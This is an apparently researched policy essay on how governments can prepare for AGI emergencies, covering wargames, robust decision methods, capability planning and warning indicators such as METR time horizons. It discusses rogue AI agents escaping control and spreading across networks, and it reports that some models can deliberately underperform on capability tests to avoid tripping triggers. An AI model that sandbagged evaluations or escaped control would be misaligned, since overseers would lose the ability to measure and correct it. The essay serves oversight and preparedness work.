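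Both turns depended on technical claims, one about how fast China could move and one about what the American company had built, and the players had to judge whether these were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. In it, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in game time, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped control and are spreading through computer networks around the world. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and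 shutting down infected machines.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of runs, ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants, about 12 per exercise, included senior government officials, so at least some of the people who might face a real crisis have practised for one.

### What players' choices can show

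Girven, in RAND's newsletter on AGI, describes the exercises as "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. The exercises are much weaker evidence of what a real government would do, because players don't answer to voters or bear responsibility for the consequences, and they choose mostly from options that other people wrote. Each group also counts as one observation, whatever its size, because its members persuade each other.

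Suppose five of six groups recommended emergency money for the American company. Even if the six were a random sample of possible groups, which they are not, the true share that would do so could be from about 36 per cent to nearly 100 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). RAND's researchers say they need many more runs of each scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

A game's design can also shape the lessons people draw from it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI futures, held over four years. They report that races to build AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But the game puts players in something close to a race between countries and companies, so they could hardly have found that no race would happen. The people who ran the sessions also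 drew the lessons, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

Exercises are better at exposing gaps. If people who know Washington well cannot say who would check a company's claim to have built AGI, that is worth knowing even if it comes up in only one run. The results are also biased, because players can ask for more experts, backups and plans without giving anything up. Facilitators could give each group a fixed budget, so that it had to choose, for example, between secure communications for the power grid and a team to analyse rogue AI.

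### Vivid stories and comfortable middles

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts by 2030, training gives it hidden goals, nobody detects them, and people hand it critical systems anyway. Suppose an official gives the first event a 40 per cent chance, and each of the others an even chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has only a 5 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

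This effect may be strongest for alarming futures. GO-Science reports that when researchers showed the first British scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. It adds that the consultation had to be small and quick. Officials are more used to such material, but they are probably not immune.

A policy measure rarely depends on every part of a scenario. Research into detecting hidden goals, for example, is useful if AI surpasses experts and acquires such goals. On the same numbers, the chance of both is 20 per cent, four times that of the full scenario. Officials could list the parts of a scenario that each measure depends on, and consider only those parts when deciding how seriously to take the scenario.

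Another objection is that people who read a set of scenarios tend to settle on the middle one as the sensible forecast. The British set encourages this because Augmented Growth, the third of five, has a middling score for AI capability and is also the most pleasant, with a boom, stable employment and top scores for security and cooperation. Transformation Economy has the same capability score, yet unemployment there reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. Reading both scenarios shows that average progress in AI does not guarantee an average outcome, but an official who reads only the summary might miss this.

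An even number of scenarios, like the OECD's four, at least leaves no obvious middle one for readers to choose by default. The Ottawa organisers went further by choosing mostly extremes, but their readers may conclude that superintelligence by 2030 is the normal expectation. A set of scenarios probably cannot avoid both problems, so it matters who presents it and what else officials read.

### Whether scenario work changes decisions

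GO-Science reports that its scenarios have been in regular demand and wide use across government. That is evidence of interest, but a department can hold a workshop without changing its decisions. The account of the health department's work describes how the department adapted the scenarios and whom it interviewed, but does not mention any contract, budget or policy that changed as a result.

Scenarios have influenced other expert work. The first British set informed the 2023 summit, and the OECD says its trajectories contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Officials may also learn from helping to write scenarios. Staff from 13 British departments and agencies joined the workshops for the 2026 edition, and people who have argued about loss of control may respond faster if it happens. This benefit is plausible, but it could be observed only in a crisis, if at all.

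A government could test at little cost whether stress tests change teams' plans. Each team would write down its plan and budget before the stress test, and six months later somebody outside the team would check what had changed. Some plans would have changed anyway, so the government would need a comparison group. Suppose 40 teams want a stress test, and officials choose 20 at random to have it this year while the other 20 wait. If nine of the first group and five of the second change their plans, the stress test probably accounts for about four of the nine changes, though with so few teams the difference could be due to chance. The outside reviewer would also have to judge whether the new plans were better than the old ones.

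## Choosing preparations that work across many futures

A stress test can show a department where one plan fails, but ministers usually have to choose between several plans, each of which does badly in some futures. Under deep uncertainty, they can look for a robust option, one that performs acceptably in many futures, whether or not it is best in any of them. Xavier similarly argues that public bodies need rules for AI that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, though he has not tested his framework.

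### Robust decision making step by step

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making, a method for finding options that work across many futures. Analysts start with the options, rather than a forecast, and search for futures in which each one fails. A government could use this method to test its options for preparing for AI systems that escape their developers' control.

1. *List the options.* Officials consider doing no new work, setting up a small standing unit with contingency plans, or paying for a large programme with its own laboratories and backup networks. They also agree on how large a loss would count as failure.
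2. *Run them across many futures.* A computer model estimates each option's loss in 1,000 futures. These differ in how fast AI improves, how much warning the government gets and whether allies cooperate. Nobody has to say how likely each future is.
3. *Find where each option fails.* Say the small unit fails in 180 futures. Analysts look for a short description of what the failures have in common. They might find that 150 of them are among the 200 futures in which AI takes off and the government has less than a month's warning. This description covers 83 per cent of the failures, and the unit fails in 75 per cent of the futures that fit it, so it is a good account of the unit's weak point.
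4. *Revise.* Officials look for changes that would help in those futures. They might draft emergency powers in advance and sign contracts to borrow engineers from technology companies within a day.
5. *Repeat.* Analysts test the revised unit, including in new futures designed to break it, until the remaining failures are ones that ministers can accept or could prevent only at too high a price.

Because the analysts chose the 1,000 futures, failing in 180 of them does not mean an 18 per cent chance of failure. But ministers who disagree about AI in general can now debate the narrower question of whether a take-off with less than a month's warning is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

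The method depends on a model that can estimate the loss in any future an analyst describes. Water engineers have such models for reservoirs and floods, but nobody has a trustworthy one for AGI, and running a bad model 1,000 times would mostly repeat its mistakes. For now, analysts of AGI would probably have to make rough estimates of the loss in a handful of futures.

### How the choice depends on the rule

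Suppose officials reduce the example to three futures and make their own estimates of the losses. Each loss includes the cost of the preparations and the harm they fail to prevent. Each number in brackets is a regret, which is the loss from a choice in a given future minus the loss from the best choice for that future.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest loss | Largest regret |
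|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new work | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (65) | 100 | 65 |
| Small unit | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 60 (25) | 60 | 25 |
| Large programme | 30 (30) | 20 (5) | 35 (0) | 35 | 30 |

If AI takes off, for example, the programme is the best choice, with a loss of 35. A government with only the unit loses 60, so its regret is 25.

If ministers use the minimax regret rule, they choose the unit, because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option. Under minimax loss, they compare only each option's worst outcome and choose the programme, because it never loses more than 35. Ministers who are willing to use probabilities can instead choose the option with the lowest expected loss, but which option that is depends on whose probabilities they use.

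| Chance of slow, continued and take-off | No new work | Small unit | Large programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 4.6 | 6.5 | 29.2 | No new work |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 15.0 | 10.3 | 27.8 | Small unit |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 62.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | Large programme |

So a sensible person could defend any of the three options, and no rule is neutral. Minimax loss suits ministers who care most about surviving the worst future, but it does not count the 30 they would waste if progress slowed. Minimax regret suits those who fear overpreparing almost as much as underpreparing, but it gives no extra weight to a future that everyone thinks likely.

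Even so, ministers may not need to agree on the probabilities. The programme has a lower expected loss than the unit only if the probability of take-off is greater than the probability of slow progress plus a fifth of the probability of continued progress. One official might put the chances of slow progress, continued progress and take-off at 80, 15 and 5 per cent, while a colleague might put them at 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The colleague thinks take-off is four times as likely as the official does, but the unit has the lowest expected loss under both sets of probabilities.

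Improving an option can also help more than arguing about which decision rule to use. Suppose the emergency powers and the contracts change the unit's losses to 7, 16 and 45. Its largest regret then falls from 25 to 10. For someone who thinks take-off has a 50 per cent chance, its expected loss is 28.7, slightly lower than the programme's 29.5. Ministers who use minimax loss would still choose the programme, but most of the others could now agree on the unit.

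### Who fills in the table

All these results depend on nine invented losses. If the loss with the original unit in a take-off were 66 instead of 60, its largest regret would be 31, and minimax regret would favour the programme. Nobody can estimate losses in an unprecedented future to within 10 per cent. The officials best placed to estimate these losses may also hope to run the unit, which would give them a reason to choose 60.

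Whoever lists the options can also influence the choice. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, to take over the largest AI companies, with losses of 60, 50 and 10. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it lowers the smallest loss in a take-off from 35 to 10, which raises the unit's largest regret from 25 to 50. The programme's largest regret stays at 30, so it now wins. An official who wanted the programme could help it by proposing a drastic option that everyone would reject. This is a known fault of minimax regret. With expected loss or minimax loss, a new option may win, but it cannot change the order of the others.

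A government can limit such tricks by asking several people to estimate the losses separately and by publishing how much each estimate would have to change to alter the choice. Here ministers would learn that the unit's advantage disappears if its loss in a take-off is more than 5 points higher than estimated. They might then spend money on improving that estimate before funding the unit.

### Planning by capability

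A real government has dozens of possible measures and could not estimate a loss for each of them in every future. It is simpler to ask what the state would have to be able to do. Defence ministries developed this approach, called capability-based planning, and emergency planners later took it up. Planners take a range of scenarios, work out the tasks in each and group the tasks into capabilities. Extra hospital beds, for instance, would help after an earthquake, a chemical attack or a new disease.

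The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) is the largest published example. Planners began with 15 scenarios, including a nuclear bomb, pandemic influenza, a major hurricane and a cyberattack. They used these to help build a catalogue of nearly 4,800 tasks, from which they derived 37 capabilities, such as evacuation, laboratory testing and mass care. Many entries include measures that an exercise can test. In an evacuation with advance warning, for example, everyone should be out within 72 hours of the order. The working groups that set the target levels were told not to let existing resources limit their thinking, so the list describes an ideal and gives little help in deciding what to buy first.

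Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The Department of Homeland Security said this was because the country had less experience of terrorism than of natural disasters. Mengesha and colleagues say that this skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit for the US Congress, suggests that the effect was limited. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on an earlier version of the list were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as attacks. The exceptions were mainly in prevention, since intelligence work that may stop an attack can't stop a natural disaster.

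The emphasis on terrorism had a clearer effect on spending. Over four years the department awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments, mainly to deal with terrorism, and local emergency services told GAO that the grants focused too much on it. Congress and the president had also asked for this emphasis, so the scenarios were not the only cause.

Listing capabilities also does not ensure that anyone acquires them. As of April 2009, officials had not finished 49 of the 72 plans for putting national emergency policies into practice, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009). FEMA was building a system to assess capabilities but lacked a complete schedule for developing the measurements it needed. Mengesha's team writes as if the 2007 list were still in use, but the approach continued under a new list. The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* calls the 2007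 list "former" and matches each of its 37 entries to one of a new set of "core capabilities".

Britain's equivalent is the Cabinet Office's National Capabilities Assessment. The UK Government's (2025) resilience action plan describes it as a second check, after departments have examined their own plans. The Cabinet Office reports that the 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge its conclusions. The assessment is internal, and the public account says only that the government is dealing with the "systemic findings", so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 23 capabilities would work against a rogue AI system.

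The national risk register treats AI as a long-term problem, so Mengesha and colleagues regard this assessment as the only existing British route to preparing for sudden AI emergencies. But the assessors test capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, the kind the register uses, and would need AI scenarios before they could test the relevant capabilities. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses national security risks and is considering using several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. That would make robust planning easier, because a capability that works in one version of an emergency may be useless in another.

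### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and four colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried to supply the missing scenarios and work out from them which capabilities a state would need. They chose four classes of threat and asked three questions about each class. Each question had two possible answers, which gives eight combinations per class.

| Threat class | What varies between the scenarios |
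|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether the AI is in a few hands or widely spread; whether the harm is tangible; whether recursive self-improvement has happened |
| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the user of the AI has the authority to use it that way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
| AI and biological threats | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the user has the authority; whether the AI is in a few hands or widely spread |
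| AI and cyberattacks | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the AI is in a few hands or widely spread; whether it acts without human approval |

The researchers filled the combinations with scenarios from published sources. When several scenarios fitted, they preferred the more severe one. Eight scenarios for each of the four classes should make 32, but the researchers report 28 in one place and 29 in another.

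They defined each state capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means cutting off AI systems that are already in use. They identified 65 such pairs and rated 13 of them against the scenarios, on five criteria. Three are gates, which a capability either passes or fails:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a generally competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
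- **Necessary:** the response would fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute.

The other two are scales from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities measure the harm done by the government's own action. They range from the use of money and effort alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

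Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto rented computers, and officials consider cutting off the company that rents them out. Raters first look for the earliest moment when a government acting in good faith would know it should act and would be able to. They choose day three, when investigators have identified the system, because on day one the company has noticed only odd bills. The cut-off is applicable and would stop the spread, so it scores 3 for effectiveness. It is necessary because nothing else would work. Several hospitals use the same company and would lose their records for a week, so it scores 2 for externalities. The cut-off fails the deployable gate because no law lets officials give such an order within hours.

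Mengesha and colleagues then applied five decision rules. They scored each capability under each rule by the share of scenarios in which it met the rule's conditions.

| Rule | Conditions | Would the cut-off count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable; effectiveness at least 2; externalities at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3; externalities at most 2 | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2; externalities 1 | No |
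| Load-bearing | Necessary; effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst-case | Necessary; effectiveness at least 2; the scenario threatens human existence | Only if the scenario is that severe |

Some of these names are misleading. A "no-regret" capability can still do significant harm to bystanders, as the cut-off does to patients, and the team does not calculate regret when applying that label. The team also uses "minimax" for its load-bearing rule, which tests whether a capability has a substitute and does not compare the worst losses. Ministers could misread the results if they expect either term to mean what it does in the regret table.

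### What the pilot found

Coordination, which means mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked high under most rules. If that ranking held up in a full study, a government could begin coordinating before its ministers agreed on how much risk to accept.

Up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable in loss-of-control scenarios. Few were indispensable in biological scenarios, and none were in one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities it needs "may effectively hold nothing".

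They also found that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before a crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could assemble at short notice was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where health and security agencies already do some of the work. Only containment was unique to existential scenarios when compared with global catastrophes. It took four forms, aimed at computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure.

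The pilot is too small to settle any of this, because each capability received at most two ratings, all from the researchers themselves. One person rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would have to consider 1,820 pairs and assign up to 9,100 scores. The team tried using language models as raters but says that someone must first check them against human experts. Even an expert would be making an informed guess about actions that no state has ever taken.

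The 12-of-13 result is particularly fragile because it depends on many separate judgements all being right. If each judgement that a capability was indispensable had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 12 were right would be 28 per cent. The finding that governments need to prepare in advance is probably more reliable, since it would hold even if several judgements were wrong.

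### Cheap coordination and costly containment

Critics could object that robust methods favour measures that help a little in almost every scenario over those that matter most. Suppose there are 28 scenarios, each of which would cost £10 billion. A coordination centre would reduce the loss by 10 per cent in all of them. A legal power to shut down data centres, backed by trained staff, would prevent 80 per cent of the loss in seven and none in the rest. Officials who count the scenarios in which each measure helps would choose the coordination centre, even though the legal power would save £56 billion across all the scenarios and the centre only £28 billion.

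Broad labels may also make coordination look better than it is. The pilot's raters reinterpreted each capability for each scenario. Mobilising institutions, for example, might mean calling in hospital managers during an epidemic and bank supervisors during a cyberattack. A government would have to fund these separately, and each would have scored lower if the researchers had listed it as its own capability.

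Coordination matters because a power to shut down data centres is little use if nobody knows who may give the order. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and check what working relationships they have with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite Chatham House research that found governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, when they needed them to be in place already. Both steps cost little, so a government can take them without giving up more powerful measures.

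The danger is that ministers take the cheap steps and consider the job done. If the pilot's results are right and responding to a loss-of-control crisis requires 12 capabilities, a government that has only appointed a lead department still lacks most of them.

Those results also raise a problem for ranking capabilities one at a time. If a government can afford only five, the top five might all be among the 12 needed for loss of control. If the team is right, those five would achieve nothing against loss of control without the other seven. A different five might complete the response to two biological threats. Officials would do better to compare whole sets of capabilities and their costs, but the pilot did not estimate costs. In practice the choice is probably less stark, because disconnecting half of the infected computers could still gain time.

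### The probabilities hidden in a set of scenarios

The pilot counts every scenario equally, which gives it the hidden weights that Bayesians object to, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Recursive self-improvement has happened in four of its eight loss-of-control scenarios, so a capability that helps in those four and no others scores 50 per cent. An official who thought that only one loss-of-control crisis in ten would involve recursive self-improvement would give it 10 per cent.

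The scenarios also lean towards rapid progress and severe harm. The team checked them against the British government's five futures for 2030 and found that each scenario could occur in at least two, sometimes in a weaker form. It concludes that the resulting preparations are no-regret under the government's own view of what is uncertain, but this is too strong, because a scenario that fits two futures may be absent from the other three. Only about 14 per cent of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, the future with the least AI progress and disruption, so an official who expected that future would have much less reason to pay for the preparations.

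Rules based only on the worst case avoid the counting problem but depend heavily on which extreme scenarios someone includes. Suppose an official adds a column to the regret table for a take-off that leads to war, with losses of 300 for no new work, 250 for the original unit and 150 for the programme. The unit's largest regret rises from 25 to 100 while the programme's stays at 30, so the programme becomes the preferred option. The official presumably left out a war started by aliens because it seemed too unlikely, which is itself a judgement of probability.

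Supporters of robust methods can answer that every analyst, including one who uses probabilities, leaves out most possible futures, and that a published set of questions at least lets critics see what is missing. They can also test how much the hidden weights matter by recalculating the ranking with different ones, which takes almost no effort once raters have scored the capabilities. Officials could give recursive self-improvement a 5 per cent chance, then 50, then 90. If the same capabilities stay at the top, the disagreement about probability does not affect what to do first. If the order changes at 30 per cent, officials can ask forecasters whether the chance is above or below that figure.

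## Warning signs and agreed triggers

A government that starts with small preparations also has to decide when to go further. It can settle much of this in advance by choosing which developments to follow. An indicator is anything measurable that gives information about a risk, such as the rate of sea level rise. A signpost is an indicator that a particular plan depends on, so somebody has the job of following it. Dutch planners use the rate of sea level rise in this way. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a review or a response. The Dutch would have a trigger if ministers agreed to start replacing a storm surge barrier once the rate passed, say, 6 millimetres a year.

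### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and three colleagues published the best-known version of this approach in 2013, calling it "dynamic adaptive policy pathways". As in the Dutch research on sea level rise, planners first identify the breaking point, then estimate when it will be reached. Suppose a power company protects its network by having staff check for intruders every morning.

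1. *Find the breaking point.* Engineers judge that the checks will fail once AI can carry out, unaided, a software project that takes a skilled person four weeks, or 160 working hours.
2. *List what could come next.* A night shift would help for a while. A separate control network would last much longer, but takes 18 months to build.
3. *Map the routes.* Planners draw each measure as a line that ends where the measure would stop working, and mark the points where they could switch to another. The night shift leaves the separate network open as a later step, but a ten-year contract for one shared network would close off that route.
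4. *Act now on what is robust.* The company hires the night shift and avoids the long contract.
5. *Set the trigger.* It follows the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and starts building at least 18 months before it expects the breaking point.

The right signpost depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI systems have been shown to do, even if those systems are not yet on sale. They would tie help for workers to observed job losses and wages, but warn that a government must build the means to help them beforehand, because changing benefits and retraining programmes takes years.

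### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the obvious signpost for the power company. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then runs each AI system on it six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the system's horizon at 50 per cent success, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

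chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and about 9 per cent of 160-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a system can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The model completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. On 20 November METR published results from a harder set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).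 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Measurements of AI performance are weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a correspondingly wide range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of about 12 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, so at four months per doubling, an official could be wrong by 15 months about where AI stands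 today, before making any forecast.

The doublings may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The best systems passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so growth rates that include those months may overstate how fast AI will progress on longer tasks.

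A more basic criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task, that none involves other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also thinks METR's human times came from a sample that was too small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It compares its human times to those of a new hire who does not know the project, and says that AI does worse on messier work. Its November tasks included some that need judgement, and the results were poor. AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

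The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put real work about five doublings behind, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam argues that performance on real work is improving much more slowly, in which case the delay is longer and growing.

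METR's results also arrive late. METR publishes them only once the model is public, needs at least a week or two to produce each result, and skips some releases.

### AI's share of AI research

The best single warning of very rapid progress may be how much AI contributes to AI research, which Sarma and colleagues call the most relevant leading indicator. The regular figures on this come from AI developers. Anthropic measures the share of its work that Claude leads, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code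 that runs finished models.

These figures measure different things, and even one measure can give different results depending on how it is calculated. Suppose a laboratory has 80 tasks of one hour each and 20 tasks of 20 hours each. If AI does all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it has automated 80 per cent of the tasks but only 17 per cent of the hours.

In the only outside check so far, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think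 higher spending and other inputs explain a good deal of the acceleration.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

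Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He has a point, but withholding the evidence means that a government without its own access must take METR's word for the conclusion.

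METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't require company secrets. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers get the same improvement for their money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July that six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Above those sums, people were cheaper. The test covers one narrow problem and does not include the newest models, but a government could repeat it every month.

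### Cyber tests

Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own cyber tests, which give the government figures that no developer chose. In early 2023 the best systems could complete cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025, tasks that take over an hour. The institute estimated that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every eight months or less. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

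The Institute also relies on experts' estimates of how long tasks take. Its results may be too low, because the same model does better with good supporting software, which lets it use tools and split up a task. In late 2024, such software raised the best success rate on one public test of software engineering by almost 40 per cent. A model that deliberately underperformed would also keep a trigger from going off. The Institute found that some models can do this when told to, though it had seen none do so spontaneously.

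When an AI does well on a test, the result can also overstate the danger. Sarma and colleagues point out that whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders depends on practical barriers that a test may leave out. For the power company, the most useful test would be an attack on a copy of its own network, defended by its own staff.

### Computing power

Epoch AI and others estimate how much computation developers use. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at between $100 million and $1 billion. Data centres take years to build, so tracking computation gives more warning than most indicators. But computing power is "necessary but not sufficient" for capability, and tracking it can miss a change of pace completely. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so an official who followed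 only that figure would have seen nothing unusual while the company's pace of progress roughly doubled.

### Incidents

Reports of real harm do not depend on anyone's choice of test. According to ITPro, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Attacks may well have risen sharply, but victims are also more likely to suspect AI, and to report it, after a month of news about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A planned law would require organisations running essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would push up the count even if the attacks stayed the same. Before using incidents as a trigger, officials would need to set a fixed definition of "AI-assisted". They would also need to count separately the kinds of attack that victims have always reported.

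### How close RAND's triggers are

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed two triggers for revising any plan that assumes AGI is far off. The first is met when AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, and the second when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

On METR's newest figures, the first trigger is close. The current horizon is one working week, so a two-week horizon is one doubling away, which would take less than four months at the latest rate. If the curve above holds with *k* at 1, today's best systems would already complete about a third of two-week tasks, so somebody could cite one success and declare the trigger met. OpenAI's figures suggest a longer wait. Its agents still fail slightly more than half of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon on real research is probably around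 two hours. Reaching two weeks from there would take 5.3 doublings, or 21 months even at four months per doubling. RAND gives no success rate and does not say whether a tidy test task is a "project", so it is unclear which evidence counts.

No published figure meets the second trigger. METR found that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI's help and that people remain in control, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The published figures are also old. In early December an Anthropic official was still quoting August's figure of 26 per cent for the share of work led by Claude. If that share had followed the S-shaped curve implied by its rise from about 3 per cent in March, it would have passed 50 per cent by about the end of October. Two data points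 are a poor basis for any curve, but a government relying on public figures could not rule out that the share had passed 50 per cent.

### The lead-time sum

The power company needs 18 months to build its separate network. If the best AI systems have a horizon of 16 hours, it has to grow tenfold to reach the breaking point of 160 hours, which takes about 3.3 doublings. In METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Other estimates lie in between.

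| Doubling time | From 16 to 160 hours | From 40 to 160 hours | Horizon at which an 18-month response must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months | About 2 hours |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 13 months | 8 months | 7 hours |
| 7 months | 23 months | 14 months | 27 hours |

A company that began building when the horizon reached 16 hours would finish in time only at the slowest of the four rates, with five months to spare. If it waited until November's figure of a working week, about 40 hours, it would finish too late at all four.

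A trigger set at or just below the danger level comes too late for anything that takes long to build. For work that takes 18 months, the trigger should be the 160-hour danger level, halved once for every doubling that fits into that time. If the doubling time is four months, 4.5 doublings fit and the trigger should be about 7 hours. The central estimates for the best systems had passed that by February 2026. If the doubling time is 89 days, the trigger should be about 2 hours, which GPT-5 already exceeded when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

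The trend may not hold. Progress could slow if developers run short of data, money or computing power. At one doubling every 14 months, the company would have almost four years between the 16-hour and 160-hour levels. Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding. If Naam is right about real work, an attacker's AI may in practice be much further from 160 hours than the benchmark suggests.

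The company can depend less on the trend by responding faster. It could spend the next year on designs, permits and contracts, which cost little, and leave six months of construction for after the trigger. If construction started at 40 hours, it would finish on time or a few days late at every rate in the table. If progress then slowed, the company would have wasted only what it spent on the paperwork.

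### False alarms

A trigger sensitive enough to give early warning will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a dangerous jump in what AI can do, and a trigger goes off in 90 per cent of the years with a jump and 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, there would be on average 45 real alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

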